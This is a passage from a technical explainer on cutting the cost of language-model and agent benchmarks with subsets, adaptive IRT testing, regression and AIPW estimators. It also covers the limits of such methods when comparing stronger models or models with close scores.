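| tinyBenchmarks | 2.08 | 0.927 | 1.27 | 0.937 |
| Random, signature | 1.81 | 0.933 | 1.36 | 0.938 |
| Most disagreement, signature | 1.07 | 0.987 | 1.01 | 0.984 |

Most of the reduction in error comes from the prediction step. On MMLU, using signatures with random questions cuts the error by 1.64 points, and choosing questions by disagreement cuts it by another 0.74. The choice of questions matters more for ranking on MMLU, accounting for about three quarters of the improvement in rho.

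These results depend on having hundreds of source models. With 100 source models, the rank correlation on MMLU was still 0.969, but with 30 it fell to 0.844, lower than the correlation from simply averaging scores on random questions. The method also needs fixed answer options and access to their probabilities, so it does not work for translations or summaries, or for commercial models whose providers withhold the probabilities.

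Bowyer and colleagues found that ignoring redundancy made their subsets worse, whereas DISCO does well without considering it. This may be because four probabilities reveal more about a model than a right or wrong mark, so some repetition between questions does less harm. The two studies used different benchmarks, subset sizes and numbers of source models, so their error figures cannot show which method is better.

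### Choosing the next question from earlier answers

The methods described so far give every model the same questions. A fixed subset always contains questions that are too easy for the strongest models or too hard for the weakest, and the answers to those questions give little information about those models. An adaptive test avoids such questions by choosing each one based on the model's earlier answers. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann et al., 2025) uses IRT to do this for language models.

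An adaptive test based on IRT works like this:

1. Before the test, the software fits IRT to the source models' answers, which gives every question its discrimination and difficulty.
2. It starts with a typical ability as its estimate for the new model.
3. It asks the question with the highest Fisher information at that ability.
4. It updates the estimate and returns to the third step, until it has asked enough questions.

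The table shows an invented run. Every question has a discrimination of 2. A question's halfway point is the ability at which a model has an even chance of answering it correctly. The software starts with an ability estimate of 0 and a standard error of 1.

| Question | Halfway point | Answer | Estimated ability | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.0 | Right | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| Second | 0.5 | Wrong | 0.16 | 0.59 |
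| Third | 0.2 | Right | 0.43 | 0.51 |

The software gives the model a harder question after a right answer and an easier one after a wrong answer, and the changes in difficulty get smaller as answers accumulate. With these parameters, a question whose halfway point is two units from the model's ability provides only about a fourteenth as much information as one whose halfway point matches it. A fixed subset with many such poorly matched questions could therefore need many times as many questions as an adaptive test to reach the same precision.

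Adaptive tests are well suited to checkpoints. A model's ability can change a lot during training, so questions at the right level for an early checkpoint may be too easy for the finished model. An adaptive test can move to harder questions as the model improves.

Such a test estimates a model's ability rather than the percentage of questions it would answer correctly. To estimate an MMLU score, the software still has to predict the model's answers to all the questions the test skipped, so the estimate, like p-IRT's, can be inaccurate if the formula fits the model badly.

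### Stopping when the result is certain enough

An adaptive test can also vary the number of questions it asks. In *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items*, Balkır, Pernthaller and colleagues (2026) stop testing once the ranking of the models is certain enough. Suppose two models have estimated abilities of 0.8 and 0.2, each with a standard error of 0.2. The standard error of the gap is 0.28, so the gap is 2.1 standard errors. The probability that the first model is better is then about 98%, and testing could stop. If the estimates were 0.5 and 0.4, the probability would be only 64%. Reaching 95% would take about 540 well-aimed questions per model, assuming the questions were like those in the invented run and the gap stayed the same. This rule saves the most questions on models that are easy to tell apart, and it needs a maximum number of questions for models that may be equally good.

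Balkır and colleagues also extend IRT to tasks with graded results, such as summaries scored between 0 and 1. In the formula, as Bowyer and colleagues describe it, the expected score depends on the model's ability minus the question's difficulty. Actual scores vary most when the expected score is one half and least when it is near 0 or 1.

*BayesAME* (Cordero Encinar, Cemgil and colleagues, 2026) estimates a model's score instead of its ranking, and uses the uncertainty of that estimate to decide how many questions to ask. It groups questions on which the source models have exactly the same results. Its initial estimate for the new model in each group is the source models' average. If the new model then misses a question that most source models got right, the method lowers its estimate for that group and, to a lesser extent, for groups with similar results. Each new question is the one expected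 to reduce the uncertainty of the full score the most.

Testing stops when the estimate has barely moved over a number of recent questions and its 95% interval is narrow enough. The evaluator sets both limits. In the experiments, the permitted interval width ranged from 0.5 to 3 points. Strict limits can make the test long. For a model with 80% accuracy, a random sample of MMLU-Pro would need about 4,070 questions to give an interval two points wide. Better predictions reduce that number, but 100 questions are unlikely to give this much precision.

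Cordero Encinar and colleagues compared their method with the plain average of random questions on seven benchmarks, with ten target models each. Their summary measure combines the errors at all subset sizes but gives more weight to larger subsets, so it is a poor guide to accuracy on very short tests. The table shows how much lower their method's combined error was when half of the available models served as source models.

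| Benchmark and scoring | Random questions, BayesAME's prediction | Chosen questions, BayesAME's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA, right or wrong | 13% | 20% |
| MMLU-Pro, probability of right answer | 38% | 53% |
| MMLU-Pro, right or wrong | 25% | 25% |

As in DISCO, most of the gain comes from better prediction. The two columns are equal in the last row because BayesAME goes back to choosing questions at random when many questions have identical patterns of right and wrong answers. Otherwise, it would rely too heavily on a few answers to represent large groups of questions.

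The study concludes that recording probabilities greatly improves the estimates, but the comparison is not quite fair because the two kinds of scoring measure different things. Right-or-wrong scoring measures a model's accuracy, while the alternative measures the average probability the model gives to the right answer. This probability varies less from question to question than a right-or-wrong score, so its average is easier to estimate by any method. Even simply averaging the scores on random questions gave a 31% lower combined error on MMLU-Pro with probabilities. Someone who wants the usual accuracy score would not get the whole benefit.

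### The cost of giving models different questions

When each model answers a different set of questions, raw percentages are not comparable, so the ranking depends on the IRT parameters. If those parameters are wrong, the ranking can be wrong even if the software graded every answer accurately.

Evaluators also lose the extra precision of question-by-question comparison wherever two models answer different questions. An adaptive test has to make up for this by choosing questions that reveal more about each model.

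Strictly adaptive tests can also be slow, because a GPU works most efficiently on many prompts at once and the test cannot choose the next question until the model has answered the last one. Bowyer and colleagues give this as one reason to prefer a fixed subset, along with simplicity and results that are easier to interpret. A test with a tenth as many questions could still take longer if it ran them one at a time.

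Evaluators can reduce this cost by choosing questions in batches, which gave similar accuracy when Cordero Encinar and colleagues tried it. Their method suits batches because its formula for uncertainty depends on which questions the model has answered, not on whether it answered correctly. The answers affect the order only through two settings that the software re-estimates from time to time. Two models may therefore get similar questions in a similar order, which also makes them easier to compare. In an IRT-based test, each answer can change the next question, so using batches would lose some of the benefit of adapting to the answers.

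They also tried testing ten models together, so that one model's answers helped predict another's. This reduced the number of questions needed when the models had similar answer patterns, as checkpoints from one training run might. For a random set of ten models, it was slightly worse than testing each model separately.

### Starting without past scores

A new or private benchmark has no record of past results, so some researchers choose questions by their content. In *Coresets Before Score Sets*, Yao, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) picked questions whose text and reference answers resembled those of many others. With 200 questions from 35 benchmarks, their average error was 5.3% of a model's overall score, compared with 7.9% for random questions. In *CoT-Core*, Pan, Tang and colleagues (2026) had a language model write out its reasoning for every question, then grouped questions with similar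 reasoning. With 5% of MMLU's questions, this lowered the error from 1.49 points to 1.18 but did not change the accuracy of the ranking.

When only a few source models are available, an evaluator can use their internal states to choose questions, provided the models are open. *Learning More from Less* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) groups questions by the internal states of ten source models. With 50 questions from GSM8K, this method reached a rank correlation of 0.938, compared with 0.917 for random questions and 0.896 for the tinyBenchmarks method.

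### Gains on familiar models

Most of the gains in these experiments were measured on target models that resembled the source models. Bowyer and colleagues checked how much the methods rely on related models by leaving whole families, such as Qwen or Llama, out of the source models. On six benchmarks with 10% subsets, the average error of mRMR with kernel ridge regression was 1.52 points in the ordinary test and 1.50 for the excluded families, while tau fell from 0.81 to 0.80. The error of the tinyBenchmarks blend rose from 1.83 to 2.08. Regression can therefore estimate scores for an unfamiliar family, at least when those scores are within the usual range.

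This is good evidence for using regression to compare ordinary models under a fixed protocol, but less direct evidence for using it to test checkpoints, which Bowyer and colleagues suggest as an application. The leaderboard models in their main experiments were released models, and a half-trained model may have a pattern of right and wrong answers that is rare among them. A developer could test this by running the full benchmark on some checkpoints from an earlier training run and using them as source models.

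Accurate in-distribution results don't guarantee accurate estimates for models outside the range of the source models. Even within that range, the regression tended to overestimate the weakest models and underestimate the strongest. Bowyer and colleagues advise against using their subsets for models much better or worse than the source models. Questions of medium difficulty for the source models may be easy for much stronger models. Two such models could answer the whole subset correctly and get the same estimate, even if their scores on the full benchmark were several points apart.

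## Tests on stronger models and other kinds of task

A new flagship model is usually stronger than every model whose answers were used to build a subset. Estimating its score therefore requires extrapolation, or applying a formula outside the range of the data used to fit it. Zhang and colleagues measured how inaccurate these estimates can be in the same study that showed the value of regression on 50 random questions.

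### Eleven methods on 19 benchmarks

The study compared 11 methods on 19 benchmarks, with between 83 and 448 models on each. Five methods came from earlier work, including plain random sampling, Anchor Points and the IRT estimates from tinyBenchmarks, and six were new to this problem. The benchmarks included MMLU-Pro, GSM8K, HELM Lite's short version of MMLU and the image recognition test ImageNet, but not HellaSwag. Each target model answered 50 questions in the main experiments, which the researchers repeated 100 times with different random choices.

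To test similar models, the team picked three quarters of the models at random as source models and used the rest as targets. To test extrapolation, it used the weakest half as source models and the strongest 30% as targets. The table gives the average error, in points, across the 19 benchmarks.

| Method | Similar models, 50 questions | Similar models, 100 questions | Stronger models, 50 questions | Stronger models, 100 questions |
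|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, plain average | 4.8 | 3.3 | 4.6 | 3.1 |
| Random, ridge regression | 2.9 | 2.1 | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, ridge regression | 2.7 | 2.0 | 12.8 | 11.8 |
| Anchor points, weighted average | 4.9 | 4.0 | 5.6 | 4.7 |
| gp-IRT (the tinyBenchmarks blend) | 3.3 | 2.1 | 4.7 | 3.4 |
| AIPW (explained below) | 3.3 | 2.3 | 4.0 | 2.8 |

For similar models, regression on 50 random questions reduced the error of the plain average by 37%, compared with 30% for gp-IRT. Searching through 10,000 subsets of questions increased the reduction only to 42%, so most of the gain came from the prediction formula rather than the choice of questions. On ImageNet, gp-IRT took 29 minutes to fit, while the simple regression took 0.02 seconds.

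For stronger models, the regression's error was three times that of the plain average. Adding questions hardly reduced the regression's error, which was still 11.1 points with 200 questions, while the plain average's error had fallen to 2.0. Chance error would have shrunk with more questions, so most of the regression's error must be bias.

### Why regression fails on stronger models

The regression's weights are fitted only to weaker models, so it can underestimate much stronger ones. Suppose a simplified version has one weight, and the source models average 50% on the full benchmark, with a standard deviation of 10 points. For a model near that average, a score on 50 questions has a standard error of about 7 points, so a source model with an unusually high subset score has probably been lucky. The best formula for the source models therefore counts only two thirds of a model's distance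 from the average. If a similar model scores 60% on the subset, the formula estimates 56.7%, which will usually be closer to its full-benchmark score. If a much stronger model scores 90%, the formula estimates 76.7%, although luck is very unlikely to explain a score that high.

A real regression gives each question its own weight, and these weights can also mislead. Every strong model may correctly answer a question that separated poor models from mediocre ones.

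gp-IRT avoided most of the damage, probably because neither of its parts pulls a new model so strongly towards the source models' average. The weighted sample reflects only the new model's own answers, and the IRT part can give the new model a higher ability than any source model's. Its error on stronger models was still slightly above the plain average's, and the gap grew with more questions.

### A corrected estimate

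Zhang and colleagues adapted a method from statistics, augmented inverse propensity weighting (AIPW), to make use of earlier models without depending on them so heavily. The new model first answers *n* random questions out of *N*. Software then fits a separate regression for that model, which predicts its result on a question from the source models' results on the same question. It applies the regression to the whole benchmark and uses the predictions only to correct the sample's score:

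estimate = score on tested questions + (1 − n/N) × (average prediction on untested questions − average prediction on tested questions)

Suppose a model answers 50 questions from a very large benchmark and gets 80% right. The predictions average 78% on those questions and 82% on the rest, which suggests the sample was harder than the rest, so the estimate rises to 84%. If every prediction were ten points too low, both averages would fall by ten points and the estimate would still be 84%.

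AIPW is a consistent estimator, which means that its result approaches the true score as the number of questions grows, even if the predictions are poor. In a large random sample, the tested questions resemble the untested ones, so the average predictions for the two groups converge and the correction approaches zero. This leaves the plain score on the sample, which approaches the full score.

AIPW helps less when the predictions are poor. If ρ is the correlation between the predictions and the model's real results, AIPW can cut the variance by up to ρ²/(1 + n/N). With a ρ of 0.5 and a small subset of a large benchmark, the variance can fall by about a quarter and the typical error by about 13%. The measured reduction in error on stronger models was similar, at 12.6% with 50 questions, and AIPW beat the plain average on 18 of the 19 benchmarks. Similar models were easier to predict, and AIPW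 reduced the error by 30%.

With 200 questions, the gain on stronger models shrank to 2.3%. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to the n/N term in the formula, since 11 of their benchmarks have 1,000 questions or fewer. But that term can at most halve the reduction in variance, which would leave a gain of about 6%, so it explains only part of the drop. On the full MMLU, the term would hardly matter, because 200 questions are 1.4% of the total.

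### Whether twice the questions would do as well

The averages in the table contradict the study's conclusion that, even for similar models, no method beats a plain random sample with twice as many questions. Regression had an error of 2.9 points with 50 questions, while the plain average had 3.3 with 100. The best of 10,000 subsets had an even lower error than regression, and AIPW and gp-IRT tied with the larger plain sample. The plain sample may well be more accurate on some individual benchmarks, but cutting its error by 37% takes about 2.5 times as many questions, so doubling the sample could not match that on average.

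The claim holds for stronger models. A plain average of 100 questions had an error of 3.1 points, compared with 4.0 for AIPW with 50. Someone testing a model that might set a record on MMLU should therefore ask more random questions, which cost about a cent each on GPT-6.2 Sol with reasoning.

### Unfamiliar models and stronger models

Zhang and colleagues explain the failures by the target models' lack of similarity to the source models. They measure similarity by how often two models are both right or both wrong, compared with what their scores alone would produce:

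similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Two unrelated models that each score 80% would agree on 68% of questions, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. If they agree on 84%, their similarity is 0.5. The team averaged each target's similarity to all the source models and found that nearly every method, with the exception of the plain average, made larger errors on less similar targets. But the link was often weak. For regression on random questions, the correlation between similarity and error was below −0.2 on 13 of the 19 benchmarks, and a correlation of −0.2 accounts for only 4% of the variation in error.

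Bowyer and colleagues found that leaving out whole model families barely affected their method, mRMR with kernel ridge regression, but that testing it on stronger models affected it a great deal. In the second test, they took 30 source models from the weaker half of the Open LLM Leaderboard and tested the strongest 30% on a tenth of the questions in seven benchmarks.

| Method | Error, similar models | Error, stronger models | Tau, similar models | Tau, stronger models |
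|---|---|---|---|---|
| mRMR, kernel ridge | 1.5 | 10.5 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Best of 10,000 random subsets, kernel ridge | 1.9 | 10.4 | 0.80 | 0.60 |
| gp-IRT | 1.9 | 3.7 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Anchor points | 3.8 | 9.0 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| Random, plain average | 2.8 | 3.1 | 0.77 | 0.76 |
| AIPW | 2.4 | 2.9 | 0.77 | 0.77 |

The method that was best at ranking models similar to the source models was the worst at ranking stronger ones, putting about 24% of pairs in the wrong order instead of 8%. If the regression had only scored every strong model ten points too low, their order would not have changed, so the weights it learned from weak models must also have changed the order of strong ones. When the source models were chosen from the weakest 70% instead of the weakest half, the error was still 7.6 points.

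### How often evaluators extrapolate

Bowyer and colleagues accept that AIPW is the best choice for stronger models, but argue that developers mainly test checkpoints and compare variants of ordinary models, whose scores fall within the range of models they already have. This is a good argument for using regression in routine work, but a weaker one for early checkpoints, which may score below all the source models. Neither study tested that case, and in tinyBenchmarks' random split, the one large error on MMLU was for a model with an extremely low score.

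Maia Polo and colleagues split their models by date, found an error of about two points, and concluded that their method, gp-IRT, would work for newer, more capable models. But the target models were only weeks newer than the source models, and a newer model on an open leaderboard is often a variant of an existing one with a similar score. Their result is also compatible with Zhang's, because among the earlier methods only the plain average had a lower error than gp-IRT on stronger models.

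Both extrapolation experiments are harsher tests than normal leaderboard use, where the source models include the previous best. On MMLU, where o3 already scored 92.9%, no new model can score far above the known range. Extrapolation is riskier on new and difficult benchmarks, which have few source models and more room for higher scores.

An evaluator who uses random questions can check for the problem by calculating both the regression estimate and the plain average from the same answers. If the two differ by much more than the standard error, the regression is probably extrapolating. This check doesn't work with questions chosen by mRMR, because their plain average is not an estimate of the full score.

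### Summaries and code

Methods that work on right-or-wrong questions can lose their advantage on the many tasks that don't have a fixed set of answers. Bowyer and colleagues tested theirs on two summarization datasets, where each summary received a score between 0 and 1. Choosing questions by mRMR was no longer consistently better than picking the best of 10,000 random subsets.

They also tested four sets of programming problems on which a model may have several attempts and needs only one success. Anchor points predicted results with more attempts better than the medium-difficulty problems that mRMR chose from single attempts. This may be because anchor points cover the whole range of difficulty, while medium-difficulty problems become easy with more attempts. For example, a model with a 50% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 94% chance in four. Anchor points with regression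 gave the best estimates when the subset had 10% or 15% of the problems.

### A filter for agent tasks

An agent's score depends on its scaffold as well as its model, so a short agent test has to work for new scaffolds as well as new models. In *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents*, Franck Ndzomga tested a simple filter on eight benchmarks. It keeps only the tasks that earlier agents solved between 30% and 70% of the time, then ranks new agents by their average score on those tasks. By the IRT measure of information, a task with a pass rate of 30% or 70% is 84% as informative as one with a pass rate of 50%, while a task with a pass rate of 10% is 36% as informative.

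The table compares the filter with random subsets of about the same size. The last three columns give Spearman's rho with the full ranking, and the final column is for the worst random draw.

| Benchmark | Tasks | Kept | Filter | Random, average | Random, worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench 2.0 (command line) | 89 | 39 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| GAIA (general assistance) | 165 | 82 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
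| SWE-bench Verified, short version | 50 | 21 | 0.92 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| USACO (programming contests) | 307 | 93 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.70 |
| TAU-bench Airline (customer service) | 50 | 28 | 0.94 | 0.86 | 0.71 |
| CORE-Bench Hard (repeating research) | 45 | 15 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.59 |
| Online Mind2Web (web tasks) | 300 | 95 | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.54 |
| SciCode (scientific programming) | 65 | 4 | 0.74 | 0.36 | −0.19 |

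SciCode had too few tasks of medium difficulty for the filter to work. On the other seven benchmarks, the filter removed 44% to 70% of the tasks, making the tests 1.8 to 3.3 times shorter. Hugging Face reports a saving of 2 to 3.5 times. If every task cost the same, the median cost of testing one agent on the six benchmarks with price data would fall from about $723 to $276.

On the first four benchmarks, the average random subset did almost as well as the filter. Ndzomga calls random subsets unusable because some are so bad, but that is too strong for these four. The filter's clearest advantage is on the next three benchmarks, which have many tasks that hardly any agent can solve.

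All these correlations are inflated because each subset is part of the full test and reuses the same runs. If the agents were all equally good and differed only by luck, their scores on a random half of the tasks would still correlate at about 0.7 with their scores on all the tasks. For 100 of MMLU's 14,042 questions, the correlation from luck alone would be only 0.08.

The subsets were less reliable for estimating scores. Ndzomga measured this with R², which is 1 for perfect estimates and 0 for estimates no better than giving every agent the average score. Even with the best method for each benchmark, R² was 0.90 when one agent at a time was the target and fell to 0.65 for agents with unfamiliar scaffolds. Ndzomga attributes the drop to the change of scaffold. But R² was even lower, at 0.54, when a random fifth of the agents were the targets, so small groups of test agents may explain much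 of the drop.

The filter may also work poorly for agents much stronger than their predecessors. Such an agent may solve nearly all the medium-difficulty tasks, and the filter has removed the hard tasks that could show how much stronger it is. Ndzomga recommends running the full benchmark after any large jump in ability, and possibly choosing new tasks.

### Why agent tests shrink less

Hugging Face contrasts the filter's savings with the 100-fold to 200-fold reductions on HELM. The comparison is uneven because those reductions let a model's rank move by three or four places. More importantly, agent tests have few tasks to begin with. On the seven benchmarks where the filter works, it keeps between 15 and 95 tasks, fewer than the 100 questions in tinyBenchmarks' version of MMLU. Chance error grows as an agent attempts fewer tasks, so a test with only 50 tasks can't lose many without becoming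 much less precise. At 50% accuracy, the standard error is 7 points with 50 tasks and 11 points with 21.

Agents also give different results when they repeat a task. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 attempts at the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. Single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on the run. The standard deviation was above 1.5 points even at temperature 0, the setting meant to remove randomness from a model's choice of words. If the variation is independent from task to task, the same agent's score would have a standard deviation of at least 4.7 points on 50 tasks.

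*Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) uses the same data and reports that runs diverged within the first few percent of their tokens. Detecting a two-point improvement took about nine full runs, and a one-point improvement about 36. Ndzomga found a median price of $3.26 per task for SWE-bench, so nine runs of 500 tasks would cost about $14,700.

Scores probably vary more between runs when tasks are longer, because an early mistake can affect every later step. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of work with business software, found the most variation on complex tasks that involve several applications. On one expense claim, a Qwen model scored 0.80 in one run and 0.10 in another. Scores on shorter tasks can vary much less. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), GPT-6 Astra operated a desktop computer on 50 tasks that took about 90 seconds and six batches of actions each. Its average score over five runs was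 90.8%, with a standard deviation of 1.8 points.

Unstable tasks are a particular problem for Ndzomga's filter. A pass rate of 50% could mean that half the agents always solve a task and the other half never do, which makes the task very informative. It could also mean that every agent solves it half the time, so one attempt reveals almost nothing about which agent is better. Most of the benchmarks recorded only one attempt per task, so the filter cannot distinguish these cases. The second kind of task may be common. *AgentLens* (2026) ran one coding agent five times on 32 test cases, and the agent had both passes and failures on 16 of them.

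Differences between repeated full runs also limit how well any subset can match a ranking. *Accelerate Bench* (2026), in which agents make programs run faster, tested eight agents three times. Kendall's tau between two full runs was 0.79 to 0.86, so two or three of the 28 pairs of agents changed order even with no tasks removed. Repeating the test steadies the ranking but quickly uses up the savings from a subset, since three runs on 40% of the tasks cost more than one run on all of them.

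*EarlyEval* (2026) instead tries to cut the cost of each task by stopping an agent partway through and predicting whether it would have succeeded. This could help most on the longest tasks, where each attempt costs the most.

Tests that involve training a new model are even harder to shorten. Evaluating one model design on The Well, a collection of 16 scientific datasets, takes 80 training runs of 12 hours each, according to Hugging Face. An evaluator could skip some of the datasets, but that might change how the models rank. On HELM, changing which tests were included altered the ranking far more than changing the questions did.

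## Tests on models with similar scores

Someone who shortens a benchmark usually wants to choose between particular models, such as two trained on different mixtures of data, or a new model and its closest competitor. These models often have similar scores, and neither average error nor rank correlation directly shows how often a subset would pick the wrong one. Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta therefore asked how often a model that beats another on the full benchmark also beats it on the subset.

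### Sorting pairs by their gap

An invented example shows why rank correlation can mislead. Suppose 20 models score between 30% and 80% on the full benchmark. Three pairs are half a point apart, and all other pairs differ by at least 2.5 points. A subset of the benchmark reverses the three close pairs but ranks all the others correctly.

| Pair | Full benchmark | Subset | Same order? |
|---|---|---|---|
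| A and B | 78.0, 77.5 | 76, 78 | No |
| C and D | 61.0, 60.5 | 60, 62 | No |
| E and F | 42.0, 41.5 | 41, 43 | No |

Twenty models form 190 pairs, so Kendall's tau is (187 − 3)/190, or 0.97. Despite this high correlation, anyone who used the subset to choose between A and B would have chosen the worse model.

Yauney and colleagues group the pairs of models by their gap on the full benchmark. The first group has gaps below 0.25 points, the second has gaps from 0.25 to 0.75, and each later group is also half a point wide. For each group, they calculate how often the better model also scores higher on the subset. In the example, this is 0% for the group with gaps from 0.25 to 0.75 and 100% for the others.

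The minimum detectable accuracy difference (MDAD) is the smallest accuracy gap between two models at which a subset of the benchmark ranks them correctly at least 80% of the time. Random guessing would be right 50% of the time. A subset with an MDAD of 5 can rank models five points apart correctly at that 80% rate, but not models two points apart.

### Four benchmarks and six ways to choose questions

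The experiment replayed recorded answers from the two versions of the Open LLM Leaderboard. It used 366 models for MMLU and drew on 470 for the other benchmarks, though some of the 470 lacked complete results. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, and GPQA is the larger set that includes GPQA Diamond. The last column gives the lowest MDAD that any method reached with ten questions.

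| Benchmark | Questions | Models | Range of scores | Lowest MDAD, 10 questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU, 47 subjects | 10,631 | 366 | 27–76% | 3 |
| MMLU-Pro | 12,032 | 447 | 10–59% | 3.5 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 5,761 | 409 | 25–75% | 6 |
| GPQA | 448 | 420 | 21–45% | 6.5 |

In each of 50 trials, the team split the questions in half at random and picked 300 source models and 50 target models. They built subsets of 10 to 1,000 questions from one half and compared the subsets' rankings with those from the whole half. That half served as the "full benchmark" and had about 5,300 questions for MMLU but only 224 for GPQA. The largest GPQA subset had 200 of those questions, so its rankings were bound to be close to those from all 224.

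Two of the six methods were Anchor Points and tinyBenchmarks, which group questions using the source models' results. A third sampled from groups of questions on which the source models had similar average confidence, and a fourth selected questions that differed from each other as much as possible. The other two were plain random sampling and random sampling with equal numbers of questions from each subject.

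### Ten questions

With ten questions, no method could reliably rank models less than 3 points apart on MMLU or 3.5 points apart on MMLU-Pro. Anchor Points did best, and the others did much worse. On MMLU, tinyBenchmarks could reliably rank models only if they were at least 12.5 points apart, and random sampling only if they were at least 20 points apart.

The 3.5 for MMLU-Pro may be too low. Yauney and colleagues give Anchor Points an MDAD of 5 with ten questions on their conference poster, and 4.1 with 50 questions in a table in the paper. An MDAD should fall as questions are added, so 5 is more plausible than 3.5. Estimates also tend to be low because the MDAD is defined as the smallest gap that passes 80%, and a group with few pairs can pass by luck. This may be why the estimate for Anchor Points with 50 questions rose from 2.9 after ten trials to 4.1 after 50 trials.

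Much of the difference between tinyBenchmarks and random sampling may come from ties. A model's plain score on ten questions can take only 11 values, and the formula for agreement counts a tie as a failure. Suppose that on a quarter of the questions, one model is right and the other is wrong. If the models are ten points apart, they will tie on about 22% of random ten-question subsets, so the better one could not win 80% of the time even if it never lost. Under the same assumption, the MDAD of random sampling would be about 18 points if ties count as failures and 13 if they count as half a success. The second figure is close to the 12.5 for tinyBenchmarks, whose unequal weights make ties much rarer. The two methods also had the same rank correlation when each used ten questions from MMLU-Pro.

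### Larger subsets

The differences between methods shrink as subsets grow. The next table gives MDADs for MMLU-Pro from a longer run of 100 trials.

| Questions | Random | Anchor Points | tinyBenchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6.6 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| 100 | 4.4 | 3.7 | 3.7 |

The 95% intervals extend 0.6 to 1.2 points either side of these estimates, so the gap between random and chosen questions is already uncertain with 100 questions. Yauney and colleagues found that, with about 250 or more questions on the three larger benchmarks, random sampling was competitive with the other methods and all MDADs were 2 or less. On MMLU, random sampling and tinyBenchmarks both had an MDAD of 2 with 500 questions.

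The claim about 250 questions looks slightly optimistic for random sampling. Chance error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of questions, so an MDAD of 4.4 with 100 questions should fall to about 2.8 with 250 and 2.0 with 500. Separating models two points apart should therefore take about 500 questions.

With 1,000 questions, Anchor Points did worst of all the methods, probably because its groups became very uneven. On MMLU-Pro, 47% of the groups contained a single question, while the largest tenth held half of the benchmark, so one answer from a large group had to represent many others. Adding source models did not help much. For every method, a few hundred more source models lowered the MDAD less than a few more questions did.

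Yauney's team also tested BenTo, a method that keeps whole subjects. It chose three MMLU subjects with 801 questions in total, and its MDAD was 1.5, the same as for 801 random questions.

These results don't show that random sampling matches every method, because the team did not test mRMR. In Bowyer and colleagues' experiments, mRMR ranked models better than random sampling, at least when the target models resembled the source models.

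### Related models need fewer questions

The MDAD is an average over many pairs of models, and pairs with the same gap in score can need very different numbers of questions to tell them apart. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, calculated the number needed for neighbouring models among the top ten on MMLU-Pro, using the stricter standard of a significance test with 80% power. The second and third models were 1.73 points apart and needed 778 questions. The fifth and sixth were 1.88 points apart and needed 5,786.

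The main reason is that the second and third models got mostly the same questions right. The correlation between their results was 0.93, compared with 0.45 for the fifth and sixth models. By the looser 80% ranking standard, comparing the second and third models would take about 70 questions, and comparing the fifth and sixth would take about 520. A developer comparing two versions of one model may therefore need far fewer questions than someone comparing models from different companies.

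Even full benchmarks often can't reliably distinguish models with similar scores. Kotawala made 40 pairwise comparisons among five models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, using ARC, HellaSwag, WinoGrande and GSM8K. All seven gaps of two points or less were too small to detect reliably, as were four of the ten gaps between two and five points. All 23 larger gaps were large enough. One of the seven smallest gaps was between Gemma-7B and Llama-3-8B, which were 0.46 points apart on HellaSwag. The difference was significant under one common statistical test (p = 0.049) but not under another (p = 0.054), although both used all 10,042 questions. Under MDAD, a subset that reverses such a pair counts as wrong, even though the full benchmark gave little reason to prefer either model.

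### Thirty-two models of the same size

Models of similar size are harder to compare than leaderboard averages suggest. Yauney and colleagues ranked 32 instruction-tuned models with 8 billion parameters on MMLU-Pro, where most scored between 27% and 40%. With 10 or 25 questions, every method had an MDAD of at least 5. About half of the pairs (51%) were no more than five points apart. With 1,000 questions, most methods had an MDAD of 2, which still left 21% of the pairs too close to rank reliably.

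The paper describes the 51% as comparisons that the subset is "not likely" to preserve, which is too strong. When two models' scores differ by less than the MDAD, the subset has less than an 80% chance of ranking them correctly, but usually more than 50%. If the MDAD is five points and the gaps are spread evenly below it, the subset would rank about two thirds of these pairs correctly. Of the 496 pairs among the 32 models, about 250 would be unreliable and roughly 85 of those would be wrong, but the evaluator would not know which ones.

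### The top and the middle of the table

Perlitz and colleagues noticed on HELM that small subsets often identify the leading models correctly. The top model is easier to identify because it has close neighbours only below it, while a model in the middle of the table has them on both sides. Among the 32 models, the top model differed from two thirds of the others by more than the 25-question MDAD of 5, compared with one third for a model in the middle.

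About ten of the top model's 31 rivals score within five points of it. A small subset is therefore more reliable for identifying models near the top than for identifying the best one. How often a subset ranks the best model first depends on that model's lead. *Knowledge Index of Noah's Ark* (2026) tested this with random halves of an 899-question benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview stayed first in 94% of them, although the benchmark cannot reliably separate models less than about two points apart.

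Many leaderboards have no such clear winner. In *SOTA or Luck?*, Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) analysed 173 entries on the 500 programming tasks of SWE-bench Verified, including two tied for first with 79.2%. They repeatedly drew 268 tasks at random and ranked the entries on each draw. The two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Thirteen entries had overlapping ranges of plausible ranks and formed a single top tier. Because each draw had about half as many tasks as the benchmark, these figures overstate the uncertainty of the full ranking, but they are a fair guide to how uncertain a ranking from a half-length test would be.

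The top score also tends to be a lucky one. Xu and colleagues estimate that luck added 0.9 points to the leaders' scores. In 2025, the top score on this benchmark rose 13 times, and seven of those rises were smaller than 0.9 points. Luck adds more to the top score when a test is shorter. If the leading entries are about equally good, it would add about two points on a subset of 100 tasks.

Adding questions cannot settle every close ranking among the top models. *Position* (2026) examined the top 20 models on ten benchmarks that each combine several datasets. Rankings were least stable among the highest-ranked models, and adding tasks did not stabilize them. The paper attributes this to real differences between datasets. If so, the order depends on which abilities the benchmark includes.

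### An average error of two points

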